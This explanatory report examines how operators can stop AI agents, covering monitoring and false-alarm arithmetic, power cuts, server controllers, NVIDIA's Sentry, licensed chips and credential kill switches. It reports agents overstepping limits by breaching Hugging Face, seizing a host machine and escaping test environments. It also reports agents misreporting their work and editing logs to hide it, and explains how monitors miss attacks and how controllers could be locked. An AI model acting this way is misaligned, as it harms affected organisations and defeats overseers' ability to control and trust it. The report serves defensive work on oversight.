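An automated system can also cause damage that is visible to the people responsible for it. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the details. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, the SEC (2013) announced.

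Before the market opened at 9.30 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty router and an error in it. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms and did not display the account's limit, so the person watching had to know it. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the router stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the fault.

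The account had a limit of $2 million, but by the end Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If those positions built up evenly and all passed through that account, it exceeded its limit in less than a second. No person could have reacted in that time, but a program that compared the position with the limit could have. Elsewhere in the firm, certain trading strategies shut down automatically once they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had not connected anything similar to the router.

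The Knight case is only a partial guide to AI agents, because the misbehaviour was easy to count. According to the SEC, Knight lacked a simple control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. Some of an AI agent's actions can be counted in the same way. If the invoice agent receives 40 invoices and schedules 400 payments, a few lines of ordinary code can suspend it, and false alarms should be rare. But the Medicare case would have needed a monitor that could tell a permitted search for health statistics from a forbidden one.

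### OpenAI's revised procedure

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the monitoring works:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step.
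2. If a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to slower and more expensive automated investigators. These examine the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events.
3. The system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
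4. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it watches.

The last step of the new procedure requires the people on call to have a reason for letting a run continue. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The same mistake is still possible, because "false positive" can mean either that nothing happened or that something happened and seemed harmless. The responders in June knew that the activity was real. If they had classified it as ordinary behaviour for a hacking test, the new procedure would also have let the run continue.

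The two limits add up to an hour, compared with the five and a half hours of 19 July. An hour is still too long for some failures. Knight's whole disaster took less than that, and on 11 July the agents posted working credentials on their message board only 26 minutes after extracting the first secrets from Hugging Face.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and the evaluations involved had no such monitoring. But OpenAI made the claim about its own system after the event, and METR did not set out to check it. OpenAI also says that, while reviewing the incident, it used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour. If the claim is about those improved monitors, catching the same incident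 is an easier test than catching a new one. Even with a day's warning, a stop would have depended on whether the people who answered the page did more than their colleagues had done in June.

### When an alarm justifies a stop

Suppose that an alarm has a probability p of being true. Stopping costs C, which includes the lost work and any damage that the halt itself does to the task. If the alarm is true, stopping now avoids harm H. On average, a stop is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or:

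p > C/H

If suspending the invoice agent for an afternoon costs $200 and a real fraud would take another $20,000, the threshold for suspending it is a 1% chance of fraud. The finance director should therefore suspend the agent even if she thinks there is a 98% chance nothing is wrong.

H covers only the harm that a stop can still prevent, so it shrinks while people deliberate. In the Medicare case, H had probably fallen to almost nothing by August, so even complete certainty would not have made a stop useful.

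The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to investigate before stopping. Suppose that a check takes t minutes and establishes whether there is a fault, and that a real fault does harm at a rate of h per minute. Checking first is better when the expected harm during the check, p × h × t, is less than the expected cost of an unnecessary stop, (1 − p) × C. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. Even if its senior staff had thought there was only a 1% chance of a fault, a 30-minute check would have meant an expected loss of about $3 million. They should have disconnected the router and investigated afterwards, unless disconnecting it would have cost more than that.

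People who accept this rule can still disagree about when to stop an AI system, mostly because they estimate H differently. Someone who thinks an agent could cause a catastrophe will set H so high that almost any alarm passes the threshold, while someone who expects a few spoiled files will want strong evidence first. Making a stop less disruptive lowers C, so their disagreement matters less because C/H is low under either estimate.

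### The arithmetic of false alarms

The probability p is often far lower than the people who receive an alarm think. For example, a company might have 30,000 agents and a monitor that falsely flags 0.1% of them each day. One real event happens each year, and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching it.

- False alarms: 30,000 × 0.001 = 30 a day, or 10,950 a year
- True alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 a year
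- Chance that a given alarm is true: 0.9 / 10,950.9 ≈ 0.00008, or 0.008%

About one alarm in 12,000 is real, because real events are so rare. The monitor is still good by most standards, since it catches nine in ten real events and raises no alarm on 99.9% of the agents that are behaving properly each day. If each alarm takes half an hour to review, the company needs 15 hours of review a day. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would almost always be right. Monitors also miss some misconduct altogether, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* acknowledges to the developers who use its models.

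With p this low, whether to respond depends mainly on the cost of the response. Suppose an hour's suspension wastes $5 of work for each agent suspended.

| Response to an alarm | Cost | Harm avoided that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one agent for an hour | $5 | $61,000 |
| Suspend a batch of 1,000 agents | $5,000 | $61 million |
| Halt all 30,000 agents | $150,000 | $1.8 billion |

If a real event would do $10 million of damage, the company should suspend the agent involved after every alarm but should not halt the whole fleet after any single alarm. Suspending agents one at a time would cost about $55,000 a year. Halting the fleet after every alarm would be far too expensive, and it would also be impractical. With 30 alarms spread evenly through the day, one would come every 48 minutes, so a fleet that stopped for an hour each time would never run.

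Suspending a single agent would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. But a group of misbehaving agents should set off several alarms, which are much better evidence than one. In the invented company, a batch of 1,000 agents produces about 0.04 false alarms an hour. If false alarms are independent, four or more will come from the same batch in the same hour only about once in 30 years, counting all 30 batches. If the yearly real event involves many agents and has a 90% chance of setting off four alarms in an hour, a cluster of that size indicates a real event about 97% of the time. That probability easily justifies spending $5,000 to suspend the batch.

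The 97% is too optimistic because false alarms are not independent. A change to the monitor, or a new task that resembles hacking, can set off dozens of them in the same batch. This is the same common-cause problem as in the switch, but in the detector. Even if the true figure were 10%, suspending the batch would still be worthwhile whenever it avoided more than $50,000 of harm.

Better screening also raises p, which is why OpenAI's system includes slower investigators. If another check at the invented company removed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, people would see about two alarms a week instead of 210. The chance that any one of them was real would rise from 0.008% to nearly 0.8%. Over 99% of alarms would still be false, and staff would need to know this in advance to keep taking them seriously.

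OpenAI has not published false-alarm rates for its new system. An older system, which used GPT-5.4 to monitor the company's internal agents, gives a rough indication. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the monitor, and none reached the highest level. A top alert level that has never been triggered costs little to staff, but there is no evidence of how people will respond when it is.

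### Automatic and human triggers

These numbers are a reason to let software handle the narrowest stops, such as suspending one agent. Software can do this within seconds, at any hour, and 10,000 false alarms won't make it less likely to act. OpenAI already runs a similar system for developers who use its models. Its misalignment monitor can end a single conversation without waiting for a person, and the company tells developers that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step beforehand, so an action may already have been completed by the time the conversation ends.

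The case for having a person decide is stronger when the halt is broad. People can weigh facts that no monitor has, such as a hospital's dependence on the system that day. Also, an outsider who learns what triggers a broad automatic halt can shut down the company's agents at will. But human judgement can fail too. In the June alert, competent responders had found the right explanation and still made the wrong decision.

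OpenAI says that its "end goal" is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, and The Next Web (2026) reports that on 2 September the company told two members of Congress that its engineers were building this. For now, people make the decision. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. This dead man's switch may be the most useful of these measures, because staff could still overrule a false alarm, but the agents would not keep running if everyone missed the page.

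A restart can nearly always wait for a person's approval, because the harm from keeping an agent suspended usually grows slowly. OpenAI's revised plan is meant to settle who can approve a restart as well as who can stop a run. In July the company restarted its evaluations two days after taking the damaged server offline, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing with it. Four days later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

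## Cutting power, network access and chips

An order to stop an AI system has to reach hardware that can carry it out. The operator can cut the building's power, turn off individual servers through a controller built into each one, or close the network connection between the agent and its model. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that there is "no single plug to pull", because a strong AI system runs across many computers.

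### Building power

Opening a data centre's main breaker has the same effect as a power cut, and engineers design data centres to keep the servers running through power cuts. Current from the grid passes through the main breaker to a bank of batteries, then through distribution panels to the server racks. If the grid supply stops, the batteries take over without a gap, usually for several minutes. Diesel generators start within that time and can often run for a day or more on the fuel at the site.

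| Where someone cuts the power | What still runs |
|---|---|
| The grid connection | Everything, on batteries and then on generators |
| The grid connection and the generators | Everything, until the batteries run down |
| The output of the batteries | Only equipment with a second supply from elsewhere |
| One of a rack's two supplies | The whole rack, on the other supply |
| Both of a rack's supplies | All the other racks |

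To stop the servers at once, the operator has to cut the power between the batteries and the servers. Many data centres have an emergency power-off button that does this, intended for fires and electrical accidents. Pressing it typically sends a current to coils in the breakers on the batteries' output, and the breakers open in about a tenth of a second or less. The servers' own power supplies hold enough charge to run the chips for roughly another fiftieth of a second.

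Like the shunt trips at Salem, these coils need current to work, so a broken wire can leave the button useless until a test reveals the fault. A coil that trips when it loses current would avoid this, but then any loose wire would cut power to the room. People also press the button by mistake, sometimes thinking it opens the door, so many operators fit a cover over it.

An operator who wants to stop only part of a site can switch off the outlets in particular racks, often by remote command. Most racks have two supplies so that one can fail without stopping the servers, which means that both have to open for a stop to work. Suppose a site has 1,000 racks, and each of the 2,000 outlet switches opens 99.9% of the time on command. If the switches fail independently, the chance that all of them open is:

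0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14

An attempt to shut down the whole site this way has about an 86% chance of leaving at least one rack running. If 20 large breakers feed the same racks, and each is as reliable as an outlet switch, the chance that all of them open is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. The large breakers are better for halting everything, but they cannot cut power to only the rack where the invoice agent runs.

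Restoring power can restart the agent. Operators commonly set servers to restart automatically after a power cut, and the agent's harness may then fetch its log and resume. Before restoring power, staff need to change that setting or disconnect the agent's servers.

### Remote disconnection in Texas

Texas requires equipment for remotely disconnecting large new data centres, though the purpose is to protect the power grid. Its Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, covers "firm load shed", when the grid is so short of power that the operator, ERCOT, orders utilities to cut customers off. Counsel Stack's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026) reproduces the main provision, which requires utilities to have a protocol for curtailing power to these data centres and any equipment it needs to be in place before they connect. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and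 Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* calls this ability to disconnect them a "so-called 'kill switch'".

According to Utility Dive, the rule covers loads of 75 megawatts or more that connect from January 2026. The law firm Butler Snow instead writes in *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation* that the rule covers all non-critical customers served at transmission voltage and connected after 31 December 2025. The utility must also confer with the customer, where feasible, to coordinate the load shedding.

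The disconnection would not work as an AI kill switch on its own. The order comes from the grid operator and goes through the utility, and neither has any reason to know what the servers are doing. More importantly, the servers may keep running. Another provision in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* lets a large customer that receives an emergency order either start its on-site backup generators or curtail its load, so a data centre with enough generators could comply without turning off any servers. The Legislature's official analysis of the House version refers to backup generation that can serve at least half of a site's demand.

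Grid regulators also have reasons to discourage sudden stops. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, so a very large site that disconnects without warning can disturb the supply to everyone else. *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the state's utility commission approved rules requiring data centres to stay connected through voltage and frequency disturbances. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that voluntary reductions should not come without notice, and the law's voluntary programme gives at least 24 hours. An emergency stop for AI cannot wait that long, so at the largest sites its designers will need to work out with the utility how much load they can drop at once.

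### Server management controllers

A server management controller is a small computer on the server's main circuit board, with its own processor and memory and often its own network socket. It runs whenever the server has mains power, even if the server is off, so technicians can repair machines remotely. To stop a server, an administrator logs in to the controller, ideally over a separate management network, and sends a power command. The controller then signals the power circuits to shut off the server's main components.

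The administrator can usually choose between several commands, and the choice matters:

- A graceful shutdown asks the server's operating system to close its programs first. It resembles a category 1 stop, but a frozen or compromised operating system can leave the request unanswered.
- A forced shutdown cuts the power without asking, usually within seconds. It resembles category 0.
- A power cycle turns the server off and then on again. In an emergency this is a mistake, because the agent may restart along with the server.

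These controllers also report whether each server is on or off, so an operator can see which ones failed to stop and try again. If a script sends a forced shutdown to 10,000 servers and each command succeeds 99% of the time, about 100 servers stay on after the first attempt and about one after the second. Retrying works only if the failures are temporary, such as lost messages. If a controller has crashed, every attempt will fail, and somebody will have to cut the power to that server's rack.

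Whoever runs the machines controls them. The company with the invoice agent probably rents its servers, so its finance director has no access to the controllers. She can press "stop" in the cloud provider's customer console, which sends the request through the provider's software, or phone the provider and try to persuade someone to act.

The main weakness is that, on many servers, software with administrator rights can reach the separate controller through an internal connection and may be able to add accounts or change settings without the controller's password. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took full control of a host machine. An agent with that much access might be able to lock operators out of the machine's controller, unless the operators had already disabled the internal connection. Controllers are also an attractive target for outside attackers, because someone who steals the management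 passwords can turn off thousands of healthy servers.

### Network isolation with NVIDIA's Sentry

Cutting an agent's network access leaves its server running but removes what the agent needs to act. The most prominent new product of this kind is Sentry, from the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA (2026) announced it on 28 September, citing recent cases in which agents had broken out of test environments and some had misreported what they did.

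Sentry works alongside OpenShell, open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes. According to Gulf News' *Sentry can quarantine AI agents that cross security boundaries within milliseconds*, OpenShell permits nothing by default, and the operator grants access to particular files, tools and networks. OpenShell keeps these rules outside the agent but runs on the same processor as the agent, so an agent that took over the whole machine might get past it. Sentry runs on separate hardware, a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network device with its own processor and memory, and a server's traffic passes through it.

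In a technical post of 21 October, NVIDIA (2026) describes how this works in its reference design:

1. The agent's software runs on one set of processors, while the model runs elsewhere. The BlueField-4 unit sits on the agent's only path to the model.
2. When the agent sends a request, a gateway program on the unit decrypts it and checks it against the operator's rules.
3. A second program reads the server's memory from outside, looking for signs of tampering. The rules can require, for example, that the agent's container matches an approved version.
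4. Specialised AI models can examine the agent's messages for changes in its behaviour, either before the messages go through or in parallel.
5. If Sentry finds a violation, the unit can block the request or isolate the agent.

Isolating the invoice agent would leave its program in memory, but the program could no longer call the model to get its next step. The effect would be similar to halting the inference servers, except that other customers could keep using them.

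The company that operates the infrastructure sets the rules. NVIDIA says that tenants who rent computers on its BlueField systems have no access to the management functions. This protects the switch from a tenant's misbehaving agent, but the tenant then needs another way to order a stop. One is a connection to AI Passport, from the business software company ServiceNow. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026), NVIDIA says this connection will let businesses revoke an agent's access to software and hardware within seconds.

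### How much the millisecond claim shows

NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to move outside its software boundary. This is plausible for a simple rule, because a network processor can check an address against a list of permitted addresses very quickly, without waiting for a person. An agent that sends 1,000 payments a minute could send 30,000 in the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its responders to rule out a false alarm, but hardly any in a few milliseconds.

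But the figure is NVIDIA's own. Help Net Security, Gulf News and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* all attribute it to the company, and none of them reports an independent test. A useful independent test would include many kinds of attack and measure the share of violations the system catches and the time from the start of each violation to the last message that gets through.

The share of attacks that Sentry catches probably matters more than how fast it reacts. A rule can catch an agent that tries to reach a forbidden server. But when the invoice agent pays an invented supplier, it sends an ordinary-sized payment through the bank connection it is supposed to use. This breaks no access rule, so Sentry would have to recognise the fraud from the agent's messages, which is much harder. Axios reports a test of a different system, Anthropic's automated monitoring, on 40 simulated attacks.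 Over ten trials, the monitoring missed the same half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Sentry may do better or worse, but quarantining an agent within milliseconds doesn't help if the monitor misses the attack. Hardwareluxx also considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted activity, and notes that this depends on how the operator configures it.

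Configuration can also cause false trips. If the rules accept only one approved version of the agent's container, a legitimate update that an engineer forgets to register will produce the same mismatch as an intruder's changes. Operators might then loosen the rules, which would make real tampering easier to miss.

An advantage of placing Sentry on the only path to the model is that the agent loses its connection if the unit loses power. However, the unit is not fully independent of the system it monitors, because NVIDIA supplies both the unit and the processors that run the agent. A flaw in software that both use could make them fail together. An operator could reduce this risk by keeping another way to stop the agent, such as cutting the server's power.

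NVIDIA announced in October that the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which includes Sentry, "is now available". A reference architecture is a design for others to build from, and the same press release ends with a warning that many of the products and features it describes "remain in various stages". It lists security firms that "are integrating" support and cloud providers that are working to deploy it. OpenShell is easy to obtain because the software is open source, and it also works on other companies' processors. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* explains that Sentry needs supported hardware, so a company cannot add it to just any server.

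Companies without that hardware can buy a software stop. MuleSoft, part of the business software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios quotes this claim without reporting a test. The switch could cut the invoice agent off from the bank only if the agent's credential goes through the product's controls.

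### Chips that need a licence

Power switches, controllers and network units belong to whoever runs the data centre, so they offer little protection if that operator misuses the AI system or a thief takes the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with valid authorisation. Axios describes the proposal's "operating license" as a way to cut off the computing that an AI system needs.

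A paper by experts from universities and industry, some of them at OpenAI, proposed adding a small processor to chips to hold a cryptographic certificate, according to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*. A regulator would renew the certificate periodically and could revoke it to prevent misuse. The paper argues that chips are a good place for control because authorities can detect and count them, and only a few companies make them.

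Such a licence relies on a digital signature, which uses a pair of matching keys. The licensing authority keeps a private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. A renewable licence could then work as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores the authority's public key and a unique identity in each chip.
2. When the chip needs a licence, it generates a random number and sends it to the authority together with its identity.
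3. The authority decides whether the chip may run. If so, it signs a message that contains the identity, the random number and a limit on how long the chip may work.
4. The chip checks the signature. It also checks that the random number is the one it has just generated, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
5. The chip works until it reaches the limit. Without a new licence, it then stops or slows down.

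The chip also needs a reliable way to measure the limit. If it relied on the server's clock, the owner could extend the licence by setting the clock back. One solution is to license a fixed number of operations and count them as the chip performs them.

This is a dead man's switch, since the authority stops a chip by refusing to renew its licence. The chip keeps running until its current licence expires. If a licence lasts for time L and the decision to stop comes at a random point within it, the delay is L/2 on average and L at most. A 30-day licence means an average delay of 15 days. An hourly licence reduces this to 30 minutes, which would still have been too slow to prevent Knight Capital's heavy losses.

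Shorter licences also stop more chips by mistake. A site with 100,000 chips and hourly licences needs 876 million renewals a year. If one renewal in a million wrongly fails, that causes 876 false stops a year, or more than two a day. With 30-day licences, the same error rate causes about one a year. Automatic retries would prevent many false stops, but they can't help if the licensing service is down for longer than the licences last. Licences therefore seem better suited to preventing long-term misuse of chips than to stopping an agent in an emergency.

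The owner of a chip also has physical possession of it and can try to disable the check. Axios reports that versions of the licensing technology already exist, but that CNAS thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. If one circuit controls the whole chip, an attacker has to defeat only that circuit. Designers could instead spread many small checks across the chip, each controlling part of the arithmetic. With 1,000 equally important checks, an attacker who physically disables ten gains the use of 1% of the chip. This would make tampering with individual circuits much more laborious, but it would not help if the attacker stole the private key or found a design flaw that all the checks share.

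HotHardware also reports a proposal for chips that disable themselves when someone tries to modify them. This deters tampering, but a faulty sensor could ruin an expensive chip whose owner had done nothing wrong.

### The dispute over switches in chips

In 2025 Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, called for safety features in hardware, including real-time kill switches in the clusters of computers that run AI. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, his main argument was that most safety work is in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware." He wanted to make sure that people could do so, but did not say they had lost the ability. Ho also expected future agents to be long-lived and to work in the background when no user was present.

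NVIDIA argued against kill switches in its chips that same year. It later sold Sentry, which does not necessarily contradict this, because Sentry runs on a separate unit and, as Hardwareluxx notes, is not directly part of the graphics processor that does the AI computing. The more important difference is that the data centre's operator sets Sentry's rules, whereas a licensed chip lets an outside authority stop a machine that somebody else has paid for. Ho asked for switches in AI clusters, which an operator could control, so his argument supports Sentry at least as well as it supports licences.

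Critics worry that a switch in every chip would let an attacker shut down a large share of the world's AI computing at once. HotHardware wrote that it would give hackers "a juicy target". How serious the risk is depends on the design. If chips obey a signed stop command, someone who steals the private key can stop every chip that trusts that key. If chips only need renewed licences to keep running, the thief can keep them running but cannot switch them off. To cause a mass shutdown, an attacker would have to disable the licensing service until the licences ran out. With 30-day licences, the authority would have some time to repair the service, although licences close to expiry would lapse first.

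Splitting the key among several holders makes theft harder. Suppose any three of five organisations can sign a licence together, and each has a 1% chance of having its part of the key stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief obtains three parts that year is about 10 × 0.01³, or one in 100,000. That assumption is doubtful if all five use the same equipment. Requiring all five to sign would make theft harder still, but any one of them could then halt every chip by refusing to sign or going out of business. Using different keys for different regions or customers would limit the damage from a stolen key or a holder that stops signing.

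Nobody can add a circuit to a chip that has already left the factory. An update to their built-in software might let some existing chips check a licence, but that check would be easier to bypass than one built into the circuitry. How much the old chips matter depends on how quickly new ones outnumber them. If total computing capacity doubled every year and no one retired any chips, those made before a licensing rule would provide half of the capacity after one year and an eighth after three. That would weaken the argument against starting to license new chips. Unlicensed chips would still be a risk, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one, and an agent could move to the old hardware.

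The loss of buyers' trust is harder to solve with engineering. A hospital or a foreign government might reasonably refuse a chip that another country's regulator could disable, even if the regulator promised to do so only in emergencies. HotHardware also suggests that repressive governments might use the switch against projects they dislike. Splitting the key among several countries would help, if they could agree on who should hold the parts. Buyers who still distrusted the chips could turn to a manufacturer that didn't require licences, so CNAS says that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips carry the mechanism.

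As introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. This could help officials find smuggled chips, but it would not by itself let anyone turn them off.

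## Reaching every copy and every action already under way

Cutting the power to a server stops only the programs on that server. Hosted models such as Claude and ChatGPT run in several data centres at once, and a company may run copies of its own agent in more than one place, so a switch can work as designed and still leave the system running elsewhere. Agents also send tasks to other people's software, which keeps running them after the agent has stopped.

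### Why a stopped agent comes back

Companies that run software on many machines usually rely on a supervisor program to keep a set number of copies running. When a copy stops, the supervisor starts another within seconds, whether the old one crashed or somebody killed it. To stop an agent for good, an operator has to set that number to zero. Each region commonly has its own supervisor, so if an invoice agent has three copies in Dublin and three in Frankfurt, the operator has to do this twice. If only Dublin is set to zero, the company's routing software may send Dublin's invoices to the copies in Frankfurt.

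Other parts of the system can also restart the work:

- Queues hold tasks until a copy of the agent takes one and reports that it has finished. If the copy dies first, the queue offers the task to another copy, which may make the same payment again.
- Scheduled jobs start a new run at a set time. A timer set for 6 a.m. on Monday will go off even if nothing is left of Friday's run.
- Sub-agents are agents that the main agent has started to do part of its task. Unless the software ties their lifetime to the main agent's, they continue without it, often with credentials of their own.

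The order of the steps therefore matters. Revoking the bank credential can still come first. The operator should then set the supervisors to zero, turn off the timers and freeze the queue before killing any copies, because copies killed earlier will come back.

Counting the copies is also hard. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two separate catches, and an operator can do the same with two lists. If the cloud provider's bill lists 40 copies, the network logs list 45, and 36 appear on both, then the logs include 90% of the copies on the bill. If they also include 90% of all copies, the total is 45 / 0.9 = 50. The two lists together contain 49 copies, so there is probably one more. This estimate is too low if the same copies tend to be missing from both lists, as a copy that an employee started on a laptop at home would be.

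### A stop in the middle of a payment run

The invoice agent begins its Friday run at 2 p.m. with 40 payments to make. At 2.07 the finance director revokes its bank credential, and engineers stop every copy.

| State of the payment at 2.07 | Number | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted in the ledger but not sent | 12 | Nothing, until a person sends or deletes the draft |
| At the bank, waiting for a second person's approval | 5 | Nothing, as long as nobody approves it |
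| Accepted by the bank for Monday | 14 | The bank pays on Monday unless the company cancels in time |
| Sent as an instant payment | 7 | The supplier already has the money |
| Sent to the bank, with no reply yet | 2 | Unknown |

The stop holds back 17 payments but does not cancel the 14 that the bank has accepted for Monday. The agent's credential was valid when it sent them, and banks do not normally check it again on the day of payment. Somebody has to log in with a different credential and cancel them before the bank's deadline. If the agent held the only login that could do this, the director has locked the company out and will have to phone the bank.

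To recover the seven instant payments, the company has to ask its bank to contact the recipients' banks. An honest supplier will probably return the money, but a fraudster will already have moved it.

The two payments without a reply need the most care. The agent's log shows that it sent the requests, but not whether the bank received them. If an employee assumes a payment failed and sends it again, the supplier may get paid twice. The usual solution is to give every request a unique reference, which the employee can look up at the bank. If the bank's system checks for duplicates, it will also refuse a second request with the same reference.

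To find out where every payment stands, the company should start from the bank's records rather than the agent's. The bank's records include standing orders and payments missing from the agent's log. If the agent set up a monthly payment in March, the bank will keep making it after the agent is shut down.

There is some evidence that agents can falsify their own records. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents edited their earlier activity to make it look harmless after alarms had gone off. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had already proposed a malicious change to the code of a real open-source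 project on GitHub, and they stopped all related evaluations.

AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did on 19 July, but by then the proposal was already on somebody else's website. According to ICAEW, a human maintainer caught it and the attempt failed. AISI had turned off the models' safety filters and given the agents open internet access, so the case is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents do this. It is better evidence of the limits of stopping agents quickly, because the outcome depended on a volunteer outside AISI reading the proposal carefully.

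After a larger incident, many outside organisations may have to do similar work, because only they can search their own systems for accounts or programs that an agent left behind. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

### The UK's advice on pulling the plug

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim, with formal guidance to follow. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC thinks this may take more than stopping the AI process. The NCSC therefore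 recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model.

Cutting an agent off from its model and closing its network connection address different failures. Without its model, an agent cannot work out a next step, but any program it has already started can keep running. If the invoice agent wrote a script that emails suppliers every hour, the script can keep sending emails without the model until the network is closed. Closing the network is not enough if the model runs on the same machine as the agent, because the agent can still do things like delete files. An operator who can make both cuts is much better able to stop the agent and the programs it started. Hardware such as NVIDIA's Sentry can cut the agent off from its model without relying on the agent's own machine.

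Both cuts are easier if the agent had few connections to begin with. The NCSC sets out four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no external network at all, with the model hosted locally. The invoice agent could not work at the strictest level because it has to reach the bank, but it could work with connections permitted only to the bank, the mailbox and the ledger. In an emergency, the operator would then have three connections to close and three places to check for unfinished actions. With open internet access, nobody could list the connections in advance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate had published with the NCSC in May, recommends never giving an agent "broad or unrestricted access".

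Under the August advice, each agent should also have its own identity, separate from those of people and other systems, with only the permissions its task requires and credentials that expire as soon as is practical. An operator can then cut off one agent without locking out a colleague who would otherwise share its account. In AISI's tests, agents working towards the same goal shared accounts with one another, so disabling one agent's identity might not have been enough.

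Organisations should also make it easy for outsiders to trace an agent's activity back to them, for instance by using internet addresses that anyone can look up. A bank or website that sees strange behaviour then knows whom to call. The call will achieve more if the organisation decided before deployment who can stop the agent. The NCSC had earlier advised doing so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

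This advice is not legally binding, and the NCSC expects good practice to change as evidence accumulates. Organisations that follow the advice still have to define "immediately" in seconds for each agent.

### Kill switches for sale

Several software companies sell agent kill switches that work mainly on identities and credentials. Such a product can work as follows:

1. The company registers each agent as an identity in a central directory.
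2. When the agent needs a service, it asks the directory for an access token, a digital pass that expires after a set time, and presents the token to the service.
3. When an operator gives the kill order, the directory disables the identity and issues no more tokens.
4. A gateway between the agent and the services rejects any further request from that identity, even one with a valid token.

The gateway matters because many services check only that a token is genuine and has not expired, without checking the directory to see whether the agent is still in good standing. Without a gateway, an agent with one-hour tokens could keep working for up to an hour after the kill order. Shorter-lived tokens reduce this delay but make false stops more likely, as with chip licences.

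A gateway can block only the requests that pass through it. If an engineer pasted the bank's key into a script, the script can contact the bank directly. The NCSC counts such keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning what it could damage. The buyer therefore has to ask each service which keys and sessions it has issued, because the directory lists only those registered in it.

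Axios quotes MuleSoft's assurance that agents cannot evade its kill order, and NVIDIA promises revocation within seconds. Both are vendors' claims, and neither is evidence about keys that bypass the products. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx makes the more modest point that an agent is like a user who works nights and weekends, and that somebody must be able to stop it "without a meeting". His company builds agents with controls of this kind, so he has an interest too, but a buyer can check for free whether the person on duty on Saturday night has the authority to stop an agent.

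### Published weights

All these controls work only if the operator is willing to use them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to take the weights down, but it cannot delete or disable copies that others have downloaded, which run without contacting the developer.

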